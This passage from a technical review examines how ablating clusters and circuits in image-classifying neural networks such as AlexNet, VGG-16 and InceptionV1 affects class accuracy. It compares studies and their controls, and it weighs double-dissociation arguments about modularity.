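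A cluster can extend over several layers, but Hod and colleagues split it by layer before removing anything, because layers at different depths represent different things. They also tried clustering each layer separately, using only its connections to the neighbouring layers. They used two kinds of edge weight with each approach, which made four methods. In all four, they removed units from one layer at a time, whereas Massidda and Bacciu removed the clothing circuit from all its layers at once.

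### Nineteen random groups for each cluster

Hod and colleagues removed each cluster's units and measured how much overall accuracy fell. For comparison, they did the same with 19 random groups of units of the same size from the same layer, a control that the clothing experiment lacks.

A cluster can take any of 20 ranks among its random groups. They turn the rank into a percentile p, which is 0.025 for a cluster that does more damage than all 19 random groups and 0.975 for one that does less than all of them. The Fisher statistic is the average of −log p over all n clusters:

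F = −(1/n) × (log p₁ + … + log pₙ).

If clusters were no different from random groups, every rank would be equally likely and F would be about 0.98. A cluster in first place adds 3.69 to the sum, one in the middle about 0.7, and one in last place 0.025. A minority of very important clusters can therefore raise F above 0.98. For example, if 30% of the clusters came first and 70% came last, F would be 0.3 × 3.69 + 0.7 × 0.025 = 1.12.

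The effect measure uses the size of the damage instead of its rank. If x is the accuracy drop without the cluster and μ is the average drop without its random groups, then

effect measure = average of 2x / (x + μ).

It equals 1 if both drops are the same and 1.2 if the cluster's drop is 1.5 times the other. It describes the typical cluster, so it can be below 1 while F is above 0.98.

Hod and colleagues also checked whether the damage was concentrated on particular classes by calculating the class range, which is the largest class accuracy drop minus the smallest. The table shows their results for two networks trained on ImageNet. Each pair of numbers gives F first, then the effect measure.

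| Network | Edge weights from | Clustered | Overall accuracy drop | Class range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | weights | whole network | 2.54 / 1.205 | 0.49 / 0.790 |
| VGG-16 | weights | layer by layer | 2.15 / 1.168 | 0.56 / 0.825 |
| VGG-16 | activations | whole network | 1.89 / 1.129 | 0.63 / 0.859 |
| VGG-16 | activations | layer by layer | 1.66 / 1.063 | 0.70 / 0.876 |
| ResNet-18 | weights | whole network | 1.42 / 0.926 | 1.13 / 0.957 |
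| ResNet-18 | weights | layer by layer | 1.29 / 0.971 | 0.99 / 0.971 |
| ResNet-18 | activations | whole network | 1.30 / 0.979 | 0.92 / 0.977 |
| ResNet-18 | activations | layer by layer | 1.31 / 0.983 | 0.96 / 0.967 |

In both networks, an unusually large number of clusters were more important than random groups. The typical cluster was also more important than a random group in VGG-16. In ResNet-18, removing the typical cluster did slightly less damage than removing a random group, so the network's high values of F must come from a minority of clusters.

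The results for the class range were very different. In VGG-16, removing a cluster spread the damage more evenly over the classes than removing random units did. In ResNet-18 there was little difference. The two measures differed widely in a smaller VGG network trained on CIFAR-10. When Hod and colleagues clustered the whole network by its weights, F for the class range was 2.12 but the effect measure was only 0.407. A few of those clusters may well matter to particular classes, even though the typical one does not.

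### Related features without a shared class

Hod and colleagues also tested whether the units in a cluster respond to related features. They adjusted an image to produce as much activity in the cluster as possible, reasoning that one image can strongly activate all the units only if they have something in common. In VGG-16, the typical cluster reached about 9% to 16% more activity than random groups of units. The total includes strongly negative values, which the network would normally set to zero, so the image may suppress some of these units. When they passed the finished images through their networks, the outputs rarely pointed to particular classes more clearly than the outputs for images made from random groups.

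One of their smaller experiments shows how units can share a sub-task without sharing a class. They trained networks on pictures of two narrow digits side by side, where the correct answer was the last digit of the sum. Almost all of the first-layer clusters responded mainly to one half of the picture. Reading the left digit is a sub-task, but every answer depends on it, so removing a cluster that responds to the left half should harm all ten classes.

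Units in a semantic circuit can have strong connections, respond to related features and be important to the network without being especially important to any class. Their connections and related features are therefore no evidence that removing them will mainly harm related classes.

The result doesn't directly contradict Massidda and Bacciu, since Hod and colleagues did not choose clusters by concept. Many of their clusters are also in early layers, which detect colours and textures that matter to most classes. The class range is a rough measure because it depends on only two of the 1,000 classes. Removing one cluster might lower 20 related classes by eight points each, while removing another lowers a single fragile class by eight points. If no other class changes, both clusters have a range of eight, but only the first would fit the circuit claim.

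Nineteen random groups are enough for this study because it combines results from many clusters. They would be too few to test a single circuit, since even a circuit with no special importance would rank above all 19 by chance one time in 20.

Hod and colleagues also consider whether the algorithm simply collects duplicate units, which would reveal little about sub-tasks. They argue that activation-based clustering should find more duplicates than weight-based clustering, yet the activation-based clusters were not reliably more important, and in VGG-16 they were less important.

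Their second reply is that networks trained without dropout or a penalty on large weights should contain fewer duplicates, but still had important clusters. The evidence for this is unreliable. The tables of ablation results and image-based results give the same figures for these networks, so at least one set must be a copying error. The standard errors are far smaller than those of the other ablation results, which suggests the figures belong in the image-based table.

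### Clusters chosen by the damage they cause

If most clusters don't matter to particular classes, an experimenter could search for the few that do. In the conference poster *Using pre-trained neural networks to validate the impact of distinct clusters*, Suresh and Carter (2020) tried this with AlexNet and two broad categories, animate and inanimate things. They counted every position in an activation map as a separate neuron, for a total of 658,272. They condensed these to 65,827 summary points, then grouped the points with several clustering algorithms.

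Suresh and Carter looked for the number of clusters that produced a cluster whose removal harmed recognition of one category as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Removing the clusters they found lowered sensitivity (the share of a category's images that the network recognises) by 0.6 to 0.8 for the targeted category. The clusters that mattered for recognising animate things were mostly in the middle layers, while those for inanimate things were not tied to any layer.

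They chose the number of clusters by four-fold cross-validation. In general, this means dividing the images into four parts, making the choice on three, checking it on the fourth, and repeating until each part has served as the check. This guards against choosing a cluster that looks selective only because of the particular images used in the search.

Cross-validation can't show that the clustering found meaningful groups. Suppose there are 100 random groups of units, and removing each one really does damage animate and inanimate things by different amounts, typically with a gap of about five points in either direction. The most selective group would have a gap of roughly 12 points. That gap would appear again on new images because it is a real property of those units, even though they were grouped at random. A fair test would therefore compare the best cluster with the best random group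 from an equally long search, but Suresh and Carter report no random groups.

Losses of 0.6 to 0.8 are far larger than the gap in this example, so the clusters may be special, but much depends on their size. If the algorithm divided the network into ten clusters, removing one would take out about 66,000 neurons on average. The reported losses are also averages for the best choice in the search, and the paper mentions no separate test images, so the losses might be somewhat smaller on photographs that weren't used to make that choice.

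### Face units and object units

Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022), in *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, also identified units by the damage their removal caused, but in a network trained on two separate tasks. The network, a VGG-16, learned to recognise 1,714 people from their faces and 423 categories of objects. The ablations indicated that it had developed distinct groups of units for the two tasks, most clearly in the last convolutional layer.

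Miao and Dobs (2025) returned to this network in *Competitive Retraining Reveals the Resilience and Reallocation of Functional Specialization*. For each task, they selected the 20% of channels in the last convolutional layer whose removal did the most harm, or about 102 of the 512 channels in a standard VGG-16.

| Units removed | Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face units | Faces | 92.54% | 30.45% |
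| Object units | Objects | 52.34% | 21.19% |

Accuracy fell by 62 percentage points on faces and 31 on objects. (Miao and Dobs report the drop on faces as 59.80, but the drop calculated from their own figures is 62.09.) These are similar shares of the starting accuracy, about two thirds for faces and three fifths for objects. The network still recognised faces far more often than chance, which is less than 0.1% with 1,714 people to choose from.

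These figures show that removing the channels harms the chosen task, but we would expect a large drop because Miao and Dobs picked the channels for the damage their removal causes. To show whether the channels matter specifically to that task, the paper would also need to report how much object recognition suffered without the face units, and how much either task suffered without a random fifth of the layer.

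Miao and Dobs then trained the damaged network further, with the face units permanently switched off. Face recognition recovered fully, even when the object units stayed off as well. To find out which units had taken over, they removed the object units from the network that had recovered without its face units. This harmed object recognition about as much as before, so they concluded that the network had not reused its object units for faces. That conclusion doesn't quite follow, because the object units could have taken on some face recognition while keeping their old function. Ruling that out would require measuring the recovered network's accuracy on faces with the object units removed. Miao and Dobs acknowledge that they did not identify which units, if any, had become face-selective.

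### Units chosen by what they respond to

Choosing units by their responses and then measuring the damage from removing them avoids this circularity. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, did this with an AlexNet trained without labels for faces, scenes or any other category. The training method, Barlow Twins, adjusts the weights so that two distorted versions of the same photograph produce similar outputs.

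To find category-selective units, Prince and colleagues borrowed a procedure from brain imaging. They showed the network 288 greyscale images each of faces, bodies, scenes, objects and words, plus 144 scrambled images. A unit is face-selective if it responds significantly more to faces than to each of the other five kinds. They tested each position in a convolutional layer separately, so a "unit" is one cell of an activation map, not a whole channel. In the first fully connected layer, 35.7% of units were selective for faces, bodies, scenes or words. In an untrained AlexNet, 14.6% also passed the test, but their preferences were weaker and did not carry over to a second set of images.

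The network had never learned to name anything, so Prince and colleagues trained a simple classifier on its last hidden layer to recognise the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Its average top-5 accuracy was 61.5%. They then set all the units selective for one category to zero in all seven layers and measured accuracy again. These were among the classes with the largest losses:

| Units removed | Classes that lost most |
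|---|---|
| Face-selective | Dog breeds, "seat belt", "cradle" |
| Body-selective | Animals, articles of clothing |
| Scene-selective | Some places, large objects |
| Word-selective | Insects, "padlock", "wallet", "dust jacket" |

ImageNet has no "face" class, so it was not obvious beforehand which classes would be affected. Prince and colleagues used half of the images to find the ten classes whose performance dropped most and the other half to measure those drops, so that chance drops in the first half would not inflate the result.

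Removing the face units lowered top-5 accuracy by an average of 53.2 points on the ten classes it harmed most. Removing the scene units raised accuracy on those same classes by 2.4 points. The other categories showed similar patterns, so this is a double dissociation, in which removing one group of units harms one set of classes but not another, and removing a second group does the reverse. The result can't be explained by some classes being fragile, because fragile classes would have lost accuracy in both cases. Across all 1,000 classes, the losses from removing the face units had a slight negative correlation (−0.21) with the losses from removing the scene units.

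As a further control, Prince and colleagues removed as many random units from each layer as it had selective units. The damage no longer varied meaningfully from class to class. Among experiments that remove groups of units, this one gives the best evidence that the damage is selective and exceeds that of a control. It does not show that the groups are modules, and *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2025) warns that even double dissociations can be misleading.

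The 53-point loss is much larger than the eight-point loss for clothing stores without the clothing circuit, but the experiments differ too much to compare directly. Prince and colleagues removed every unit that passed their test, in every layer, while Massidda and Bacciu removed only 27 units and left the first three convolutional layers intact.

Prince and colleagues also tested whether selective units in different layers affect one another. They switched off the face units in only the first five layers and recorded the activity in the sixth. The response to faces there fell strongly relative to the response to other images. This is more direct evidence that units with similar responses work together across layers than Massidda and Bacciu's results, which tested such influence only for learned directions and very small changes.

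*Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) describes a model that arranges its units on a sheet, with category-selective units close together. Suppressing the top 10% of face-selective units impaired face perception, and the study concludes that face recognition depends on the face-selective region and not on regions selective for other categories. Raising the activity of a category's region also biased the model's perception towards that category, whatever the image showed, which is an effect that removing units can't show. However, the model handles more than images, and most convolutional networks have no such sheet, so the results may not apply to them.

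### Predicting the damage from activity

Some of the classes Prince and colleagues found are not clearly related in meaning to the removed units. Dogs have faces, and photographs of seat belts and cradles often show people, but insects and words are unrelated in meaning. Prince and colleagues suggest that the link may be visual, since insects and words both consist of thin lines, or that the word units respond to insects because ImageNet contains so little text.

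How strongly each class activated the units before their removal predicted the change in accuracy better than meaning did. The correlation between this activity and the change in accuracy averaged −0.57 across the four categories, so activity accounts for about a third of the variation between classes. Removing only the 1% most face-selective units in each layer gave almost the same correlation (−0.54), so the result doesn't depend on removing a very large group. With random units, the correlation was close to zero.

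Part of this relationship is unavoidable, because setting a unit to zero can only harm classes that activate it. The random control does not fully deal with this, because a large random group probably contains units with many different preferences. All classes therefore activate the group to a similar degree, which leaves little difference in activity to predict the damage. A stricter control would use groups of units that respond to the same images but have no recognisable category in common.

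The same measurement would be easy to make for the clothing circuit. An experimenter could run photographs of all 365 scene classes through AlexNet, rank the classes by how strongly they activate the 27 units before looking at the drops in accuracy, and then compare the two. This would also show whether the clothing labels add anything to the explanation. If gift shops activate the units strongly even in photographs without clothes, their loss of accuracy is better explained by whatever else the units respond to.

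## What removing circuits traced through the connections shows

Massidda and Bacciu join units whose labels are close in a taxonomy, whereas most other researchers who look for circuits in image networks join units because one influences another. *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits* (Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example that Chris Olah's team traced by hand in InceptionV1, a network trained on ImageNet. One unit responds to cars, and the three units with the largest weights leading into it respond to wheels, windows and car bodies. A taxonomy of is-a links would probably not put the wheel and window units in the same circuit as the car unit, but it could join a shirt unit and a sweater unit that have no effect on each other.

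### Removing a circuit and keeping only a circuit

Removing a circuit tests whether it is necessary, that is, whether the network fails without it. The opposite experiment, switching off everything except the circuit, tests whether it is sufficient. Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, call a circuit faithful if the network performs almost as well with only the circuit left as it does intact.

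The two tests can give opposite answers. Suppose a network recognises closets with the help of two units, A and B:

| What the network needs | Result without A | Result with only A | Unit A is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either A or B | Correct | Correct | Sufficient but not necessary |
| Both A and B | Wrong | Wrong | Necessary but not sufficient |

Calling a circuit "pivotal" means that it is necessary, so removing it is the right test, although duplicate units elsewhere in the network can hide its importance.

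### Tracing a circuit from example images

The method of Rajaram and colleagues starts from photographs of a concept instead of labels for units. For every pair of units in successive layers, they calculate

attribution = |activation of the earlier unit| × gradient,

where the gradient is how much the later unit's overall activation would change for a tiny change in the earlier one. A unit that is very active but has little influence gets a low score. With an activation of 10 and a gradient of 0.01, for example, the attribution is 0.1, while an activation of 2 and a gradient of 0.5 give 1.

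They average these scores over the photographs and, in each layer, choose a fixed number of units with the highest total attribution to the units already chosen in the neighbouring layers. They repeat this back and forth through the layers until the choice stops changing. With 100 photographs of cars and five units per layer, this recovered all four units in the circuit that Olah's team found, along with other units that respond to cars.

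### Classes built from pairs of objects

Rajaram and colleagues made a dataset called CatFish to test such circuits. They picked ten ImageNet classes that differ clearly in meaning, such as tabby cats, pajamas and joysticks, and combined them into 20 pairs. An image of the class "tabby-pajama" shows one small picture of a tabby and one of pajamas on a plain background. They then trained InceptionV1 further to name the pair.

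This design defines which classes are related to a circuit before anyone removes a unit, so nobody has to decide afterwards whether, for example, a gift shop counts as a place with clothes. A class is related to the tabby circuit if its images contain a tabby. According to the pairs listed on a poster for *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits*, tabbies appear in four of the 20 classes, so the other 16 are unrelated.

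The design also accounts for fragile classes. Each class is related to two of the ten object circuits and unrelated to the other eight, so a fragile class would lower the results for both related and unrelated circuits.

Rajaram and colleagues traced each object's circuit through the last three layers of the network, using 25 images that showed two examples of that object. They then blocked the circuit in a more precise way than by switching off its units:

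1. They ran the image through the intact network and saved the activations.
2. They set the circuit's units in the first of the three layers to zero and computed the second layer again.
3. In the second layer, they restored the saved activations of all units outside the circuit and let the network finish.

The zeros therefore affect only the circuit's own units in the second layer. If a first-layer unit also responds to something unrelated to tabbies, it can still pass that information to units outside the circuit. Switching off the 27 clothing units, by contrast, also blocked any information they carried about things other than clothing.

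Rajaram and colleagues plot accuracy against the percentage of connections blocked and describe the curves without giving numbers. Blocking more of the traced circuit greatly lowered accuracy for classes that contain the object. Blocking the units most active on the object's images lowered it much less, and blocking random units or those with the largest weights had almost no effect. For classes without the object, blocking either the traced circuit or the most active units raised accuracy slightly, because the network wrongly guessed classes with the object less often.

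The network's mistakes were also specific. Without the sports car circuit, it could no longer tell "sportscar-loafer" from the other classes that contain a loafer, and gave all five loafer classes about the same probability. If the probabilities were exactly equal, it would be right about one time in five. The network could still recognise the loafer but not the sports car, which one would not expect from general damage.

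This is much clearer evidence of selectivity than the clothing experiment provides, and it comes with controls of equal size. However, a large effect was likely with CatFish, because the network cannot reliably identify a CatFish class without recognising both objects, whereas it can identify a clothing store from its shelves and shop windows. The ten objects were also chosen to be dissimilar, so the experiment cannot show whether removing one concept's circuit harms classes that contain a similar concept, such as another breed of cat.

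Rajaram and colleagues ran a smaller test on the original ImageNet-trained InceptionV1. They replaced the car circuit's activations with those from a photograph of a banana. This changed the output for sports cars more than doing the same to circuits chosen by other methods. But they measured only the output for sports cars, so the test does not show whether the replacement also affected unrelated classes.

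They also removed a circuit from CLIP, a network that matches images with captions and can be misled by written words. The circuit responded to text, and removing it raised CLIP's accuracy from 3% to 87% on photographs of traffic lights with the name of the wrong colour written over them. CLIP could still recognise the colour of the light, so the removal was selective in a network that had not been trained on specially constructed classes.

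### Circuits for the contents of one photograph

Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Granular Concept Circuits*, trace several circuits from a single photograph. They begin with units that respond more strongly to this photograph than to 99% of other images, then follow each one forward through the layers. To join a unit to one in the next layer, they require two things:

- *Influence.* They set the earlier unit to zero and measure how much each unit in the next layer falls. If three units fall by 6, 3 and 1, their scores are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Only unusually high scores count.
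- *Similar responses.* They compare the images that activate the two units most. If four of the earlier unit's top ten images are also among the later unit's top ten, the score is 0.4. It has to be above the average for that layer.

The second requirement, like the taxonomy in a semantic circuit, is meant to keep the circuit to one subject. Kwon and colleagues derive this similarity from the network's own responses, so it can include visual likeness. From a photograph of a scoreboard, they obtained 17 circuits, including ones for the sky, flags and a clock.

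They then switched off all the units in a photograph's circuits and measured the logit, the raw score a class receives before the softmax function. The figures are averages over 100 ImageNet photographs. All removals in the same row switched off the same number of units.

| Network | Intact | Without the circuits | Without random units | Without units outside the circuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 17.17 | 6.41 | 15.66 | 16.12 |
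| ResNet-101 | 17.46 | 6.18 | 13.80 | 14.58 |
| VGG-19 | 20.94 | 12.93 | 19.03 | 19.93 |
| MobileNetV3 | 17.34 | 12.95 | 15.01 | 15.88 |

Removing the circuits lowered the logit by 8.61 on average, compared with 2.35 for random units and 1.60 for units outside the circuits. (The paper's text gives 8.67 for the circuits and 1.74 for units outside them, and calls these percentage points, which does not match its table.) The difference was largest in ResNet-50, where removing the circuits lowered the logit about seven times as much as removing random units. In MobileNetV3, a small network designed for phones, it lowered the logit less than twice as much.

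A lower logit doesn't necessarily mean a wrong answer. If the correct class's logit falls from 17 to 6 while its nearest rival's falls from 12 to 4, the network still gives the right answer. Kwon and colleagues measured accuracy only in vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and exchange information between them instead of sliding filters across it. Across three of these networks, removing the circuits lowered accuracy by an average of 33.85 percentage points, while removing the same number of random nodes lowered it by 0.81. Removing circuits can therefore greatly reduce accuracy, but these networks are not convolutional.

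The random control is also weak, because many random units are probably almost inactive on the photograph. Removing equally active units outside the circuits would be a stricter comparison, similar to the one with the most active units in the CatFish experiment.

Kwon and colleagues show that the circuits matter for the photographs they came from, but they did not test how removing them affects related and unrelated classes, though their method would allow it. In pictures of tanks, minibuses and moving vans, they found a shared circuit for wheels. An experimenter could remove it and compare the drop in performance on all wheeled vehicles with the drop on boats. They also found a shared circuit for a radiating pattern in daisies and peacocks, which are not close in a taxonomy. Removing that circuit would show whether visual similarity is enough for performance to drop on both classes.

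### Circuits found by removing everything else

In *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022) look for the smallest circuit that is sufficient to preserve a target unit's responses to images. They score every earlier connection by how much it contributes to the target's activity, again multiplying activation by gradient. They then delete the lowest-scoring connections and check whether the target still responds as before.

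Some circuits are very small. One unit in the third layer of AlexNet normally depends on 12,864 kernels (blocks of weights that each connect one unit to another), but 13 of them were enough to reproduce its activity closely. Other units lost their usual responses much sooner as kernels were removed. Across four kinds of network, keeping the connections this method selected preserved the target's activity better than keeping random connections or those with the largest weights.

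Hamblin and colleagues also studied a polysemantic unit that responds to terriers' faces and to metal cylinders. They extracted one circuit that preserved its response to the terriers and another that preserved its response to the cylinders. The two circuits used the same connections in the first layer but different ones in later layers. As a control, they divided the images at random, with terriers and cylinders in both halves, and the resulting circuits were nearly the same. This suggests that the clothing experiment could be improved. If a unit responds to both shirts and lamps, an experimenter could remove only the connections responsible for its response to shirts.

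Andrade and Konkle (2025) extend the method to the 1,000 output units of AlexNet, one for each ImageNet class, in *Isolating sparse, category-computing circuits in deep neural networks*. Deleting many connections can shift an output unit's activity up or down on all images. If every score for "tabby" falls by 3, the network may never choose that class, even though its unit still responds most to tabbies. To correct the shift, they retrain one number per circuit, the output unit's bias. Replacing lost signals with their average instead of zero might also reduce the shift.

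Each test replaces the network's original output for one class with the circuit's output and leaves the other 999 outputs unchanged. The score is how often the network correctly chooses that class, minus the false alarms. The circuits contained roughly half of the network's connections and scored 47.5% on average on new photographs, compared with 52.3% for the intact network.

Later work found much smaller circuits. Andrade, Vaziri and Alvarez (2026), in *Excitation-inhibition balanced pruning yields sparse, accurate category computing circuits*, delete positive and negative connections separately to keep the two in balance, and choose how much to delete from each layer. Their 1,000 circuits use about 6% of AlexNet and are 2% more accurate than the whole network. Circuit size therefore depends heavily on the method, even in the same kind of network.

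A circuit that outperforms the whole network also raises doubt about the sufficiency test. In an earlier version of the work, *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks*, Andrade, Alvarez and Konkle (2025) found that the typical circuit's score peaked at 188% of the original. They suggest that the full network must use inhibition to settle conflicts between competing pathways. If so, deleting the competing pathways makes the task easier, and the circuit's success does not show how the intact network performs it.

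Pruning can even produce the ability to do a nonsensical task. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, an essay about a language model, describes a test in which pruning found a circuit that did well on a task where the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. If a circuit does a task well after the rest of the network is removed, that is therefore weak evidence that the original network used the circuit for that task.

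The 1,000 circuits are also a poor guide to which weights can be removed to impair a single class. On average, each circuit contains about 93% of the weights in the first layer, so removing a whole circuit would damage almost every class. To impair only the recognition of tabbies, an experimenter would have to remove the parts of the circuit that few other classes use, which are mostly in the later layers. In layer 6, the first fully connected layer, a circuit contains only 5.2% of the weights, and the median connection belongs to three circuits.

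However, the circuits do not share connections evenly. If circuits keep 5.2% of the weights in layer 6 on average, the average connection must belong to 52 circuits. Since the median connection belongs to only three, a minority must belong to far more than 52. Removing one of these could harm many classes, even in a late layer.

### Whether related categories share more wiring

If removing a circuit harms related classes, those classes should share more connections or units than unrelated classes do. Some evidence from convolutional networks supports this, but the comparisons are small or coarse.

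Andrade and Konkle calculated the overlap between all pairs of their circuits. Most pairs overlapped heavily and some very little, but they did not report whether the overlap depended on how related the classes were. The 2026 study compared animate with inanimate classes as two large groups. The two groups' circuits separated gradually through the convolutional layers, and many connections in the later fully connected layers served almost only one group. This fits the claim at the broadest level of a taxonomy, but it is not evidence about closely related classes such as shirts and sweaters.

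*SINF* (2023) reports that "dolphin" and "whale" shared more filters in VGG-16 than "dolphin" and "table" did. This is the expected direction, but two pairs are far too few to establish a general rule. Whales and dolphins also look alike and appear against the same blue background, so the shared filters may not reflect their closeness in a taxonomy.

In *Adversarial Defense Through Network Profiling Based Path Extraction*, Qiu, Leng and colleagues (2019) traced connections backwards from the predicted class, keeping the smallest set of inputs that supplied half of each unit's activity. In a network for handwritten digits, which are related only by shape, the paths for 5 and 8 overlapped most, sharing 60% of their combined connections. The average overlap was about 50%, and for the digit 1 it was only 35%.

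Qiu and colleagues merged the paths of more and more ImageNet classes in ResNet-50. The merged path grew quickly for about the first 50 classes and then slowly, which they attribute to ImageNet having around 100 basic categories. But growth would slow even if the classes were unrelated. If each class used a random tenth of the connections, ten classes would cover 65% of them and the next ten would add only 23%.

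The clearest measurement comes from a vision transformer, in which Żukowska and colleagues traced circuits for individual classes. The circuits for two breeds of corgi shared far more connections with each other than with those for revolvers or tench, a kind of fish. The revolver circuit was most similar to those for other guns. Even two runs for the same class shared only 60% to 80% of their combined connections.

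The same comparison would be easy to make with the 1,000 AlexNet circuits. An experimenter could check all 499,500 pairs to see whether circuits for classes that are closer in WordNet overlap more. Each layer should be checked separately, because two circuits that each keep 93% of the first layer must share at least 86% of its weights, whatever their classes. A difference could only become clear in later layers.

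### From traced circuits back to the clothing units

The claim about semantic circuits assumes that a convolutional network can hold information about a concept in units whose removal mainly harms the classes containing that concept. The CatFish experiment supports this assumption, but it does not show that a taxonomy can find those units. Rajaram and colleagues choose units partly for their influence on later layers, so removing them should cause some damage, whereas Massidda and Bacciu choose units only for their responses.

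This difference could help explain why removing the clothing circuit had so little effect. In CatFish, the units most active on an object were mostly not the ones in its traced circuit, and blocking them did less damage than blocking the circuit. Many responded strongly to the object but had little effect on the network's answer. Recall, the score used for the clothing units, is also higher for units that respond strongly and doesn't measure influence, so some of the 27 units may have had little effect on the answer too.

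A direct comparison would trace a clothing circuit in the same AlexNet from photographs of clothes. The choice of photographs matters because tracing methods can pick up things that appear alongside the concept. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) found a unit for birds in a circuit for African crocodiles. They repeated the tracing on many random subsets of the photographs and kept only the units that appeared in almost all runs, which removed the bird unit but kept one for teeth. In tests that included ResNets, the resulting circuits had fewer units and were up to 56% more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of images.

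With a stable traced circuit, an experimenter could remove three sets of units, matched in size and layer: those in both circuits, those only in the semantic circuit and those only in the traced one. If removing the units only in the semantic circuit harmed recognition of clothing stores and closets more than removing random units did, the taxonomy could be used to find important units that tracing missed. If only removing units in the traced circuit had this effect, the labels would be useful for describing important units but not reliable for finding them.

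## What the results say about modular structure

Massidda and Bacciu call their groups of units circuits, and they write that most units are polysemantic. In the clothing and aqueduct experiments, removing a group of units mainly harmed one kind of scene. A reader could take this as evidence that AlexNet has separate modules, one for clothes and another for passages. Whether that is justified depends on what "module" means and on how much two such results can prove.

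### Three meanings of "module"

People use the word for at least three properties of a group of units:

- *Clustered wiring*: the units have strong connections to one another and weak ones to the rest of the network.
- *Local specialization*: the group carries out a recognisable sub-task, while other groups carry out other sub-tasks.
- *Independence*: the group can do its job without the rest of the network.

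A group can have one of these properties without the others. Suppose a layer has some units that respond to clothes and some that respond to arches, and every unit connects equally strongly to every unit in the next layer. The layer has local specialization but no clustered wiring. Its clothing units are not independent either, because they get their input from edge and texture units in earlier layers.

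Ablating a group of units shows which abilities the network loses, so it directly tests only local specialization. An experimenter can check for clustered wiring by looking at the weights. Testing whether the group works independently requires keeping it and removing everything else.

Local specialization involves two properties that the philosopher Martin Davies (2010) distinguishes for brain regions in *Double Dissociation*. A function is localised in a region if it depends on that region and no other, and the region is dedicated to the function if it serves no other. AlexNet probably still recognised most clothing stores without the clothing circuit, so this ability is not localised in the circuit. Removing the circuit caused only small losses on most other classes, which suggests that it is dedicated to clothing. However, its units may also help the network recognise those classes, with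 enough other evidence available to recognise them without the circuit.

Hod and colleagues describe an ideal modular network in which the overall task requires every sub-task, each group performs only one sub-task, and no two groups perform the same one. Removing any group from such a network would harm its performance. But removing a group that performs five sub-tasks would also harm performance, so harm alone does not show that a network is modular in this way.

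### The argument from double dissociation

Neuropsychologists have long used pairs of patients with opposite deficits to infer that the mind has separate parts. Davies repeats an example from the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice, in which a patient can read common words but not rare ones. This patient alone would not show that the brain has a separate system for rare words, because rare words are harder to read. A second patient who could read rare words but not common ones would rule out difficulty as the explanation.

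For a network with two groups of units, A and B, and two classes, a and b, the argument runs as follows:

1. Removing A lowers accuracy on a, so a depends on A.
2. Removing A leaves accuracy on b nearly unchanged, so b does not depend on A.
3. Removing B lowers accuracy on b, so b is not just a robust class that survives any damage.
4. Removing B leaves accuracy on a nearly unchanged, so a is not just a fragile class that suffers from any damage.
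5. The remaining units work as they did before the removal.
6. Separate modules explain this pattern better than any other arrangement would.

An experimenter can measure the first four premises. The fifth is an assumption in neuropsychology, because a patient's brain may reorganise after an injury, but it holds by construction in a trained network unless someone retrains it. Neuropsychologists must also assume that both patients' brains had the same organisation before the injuries, whereas an experimenter can test both ablations on the same network. The sixth premise is the hardest to establish because it requires a comparison with every other plausible explanation.

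### Applying it to the two circuits

The clothing and aqueduct circuits come from the same kind of network, so the damage from removing each can be compared. If the published table for the clothing circuit lists the worst-hit classes, aqueducts lost at most 0.03 when the clothing circuit was removed.

| Scene class | Drop without the clothing circuit | Drop without the aqueduct circuit |
|---|---|---|
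| clothing store | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| aqueduct | at most 0.03 | 0.23 |

Compared down the table's columns, each removal did more damage to the class that its circuit should support, which resembles a double dissociation. Davies, following Shallice, warns that this comparison can mislead, because a single system could produce the same pattern. Both classes might depend on one shared resource, and removing the aqueduct circuit might destroy more of it than removing the clothing store circuit. If accuracy on clothing stores fell after slight damage and then leveled off, while accuracy on aqueducts held up at first and then collapsed, slight damage would mainly harm clothing stores and heavier damage would mainly harm aqueducts.

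Comparing the two removals within each row avoids this problem. If both classes depended on a single resource, the removal that destroyed more of it would do at least as much damage to each class as the other removal. That prediction is wrong if clothing stores lose more without the clothing circuit and aqueducts lose more without the aqueduct circuit, and both rows of the table point in these directions.

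The evidence for the aqueduct row is much stronger than for the clothing store row, however. With 100 photographs per class, the difference for aqueducts is at least 20 photographs. If the two damaged networks disagreed on exactly 20 photographs and neither was better at aqueducts, the chance that a given network would be right on all 20 is about one in a million. Even if they disagreed on 40, that network would lead by 20 or more only about once in 900 times. The difference for clothing stores is three photographs. If the networks disagreed on only those three, the corresponding chance is one in eight, and it is higher if they disagreed on more.

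There is good evidence that aqueducts depend more on the aqueduct circuit than on the clothing circuit, but little evidence that clothing stores show the opposite pattern. This is closer to a one-way dissociation than a double one. A single shared resource could still explain the results, but it would then be an odd coincidence that viaducts and bridges are also among the classes that collapse late.

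Even with better data, a double dissociation would not rule out overlap between the circuits. Davies points out that two tasks can show a double dissociation even if they share most of their parts, provided that each also has some parts of its own. The clothing and aqueduct circuits could share many polysemantic units, and damaging each could still have different effects. A list of the units that belong to both circuits would show how much they overlap.

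### Dissociations without modules

The best-known objection to the sixth premise comes from David Plaut's *Double dissociation without modularity* (1995). Plaut damaged a word-reading network that had no separate components for concrete words such as "bed" and abstract words such as "loss". The damage still produced opposite deficits, in which either concrete or abstract words were more impaired.

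The network described by Bullinaria (2005) in *Connectionist Neuropsychology* had 32 units for letters, 98 for features of meaning and 61 for speech sounds, with ten hidden units at each step between them. "Clean-up" units exchanged signals with the meaning units until the activity settled on a known word. The network learned 40 words. Concrete words had more features of meaning than abstract ones, an assumption also found in an earlier version of the work, *Effects of Word Abstractness in a Connectionist Model of Deep Dyslexia*.

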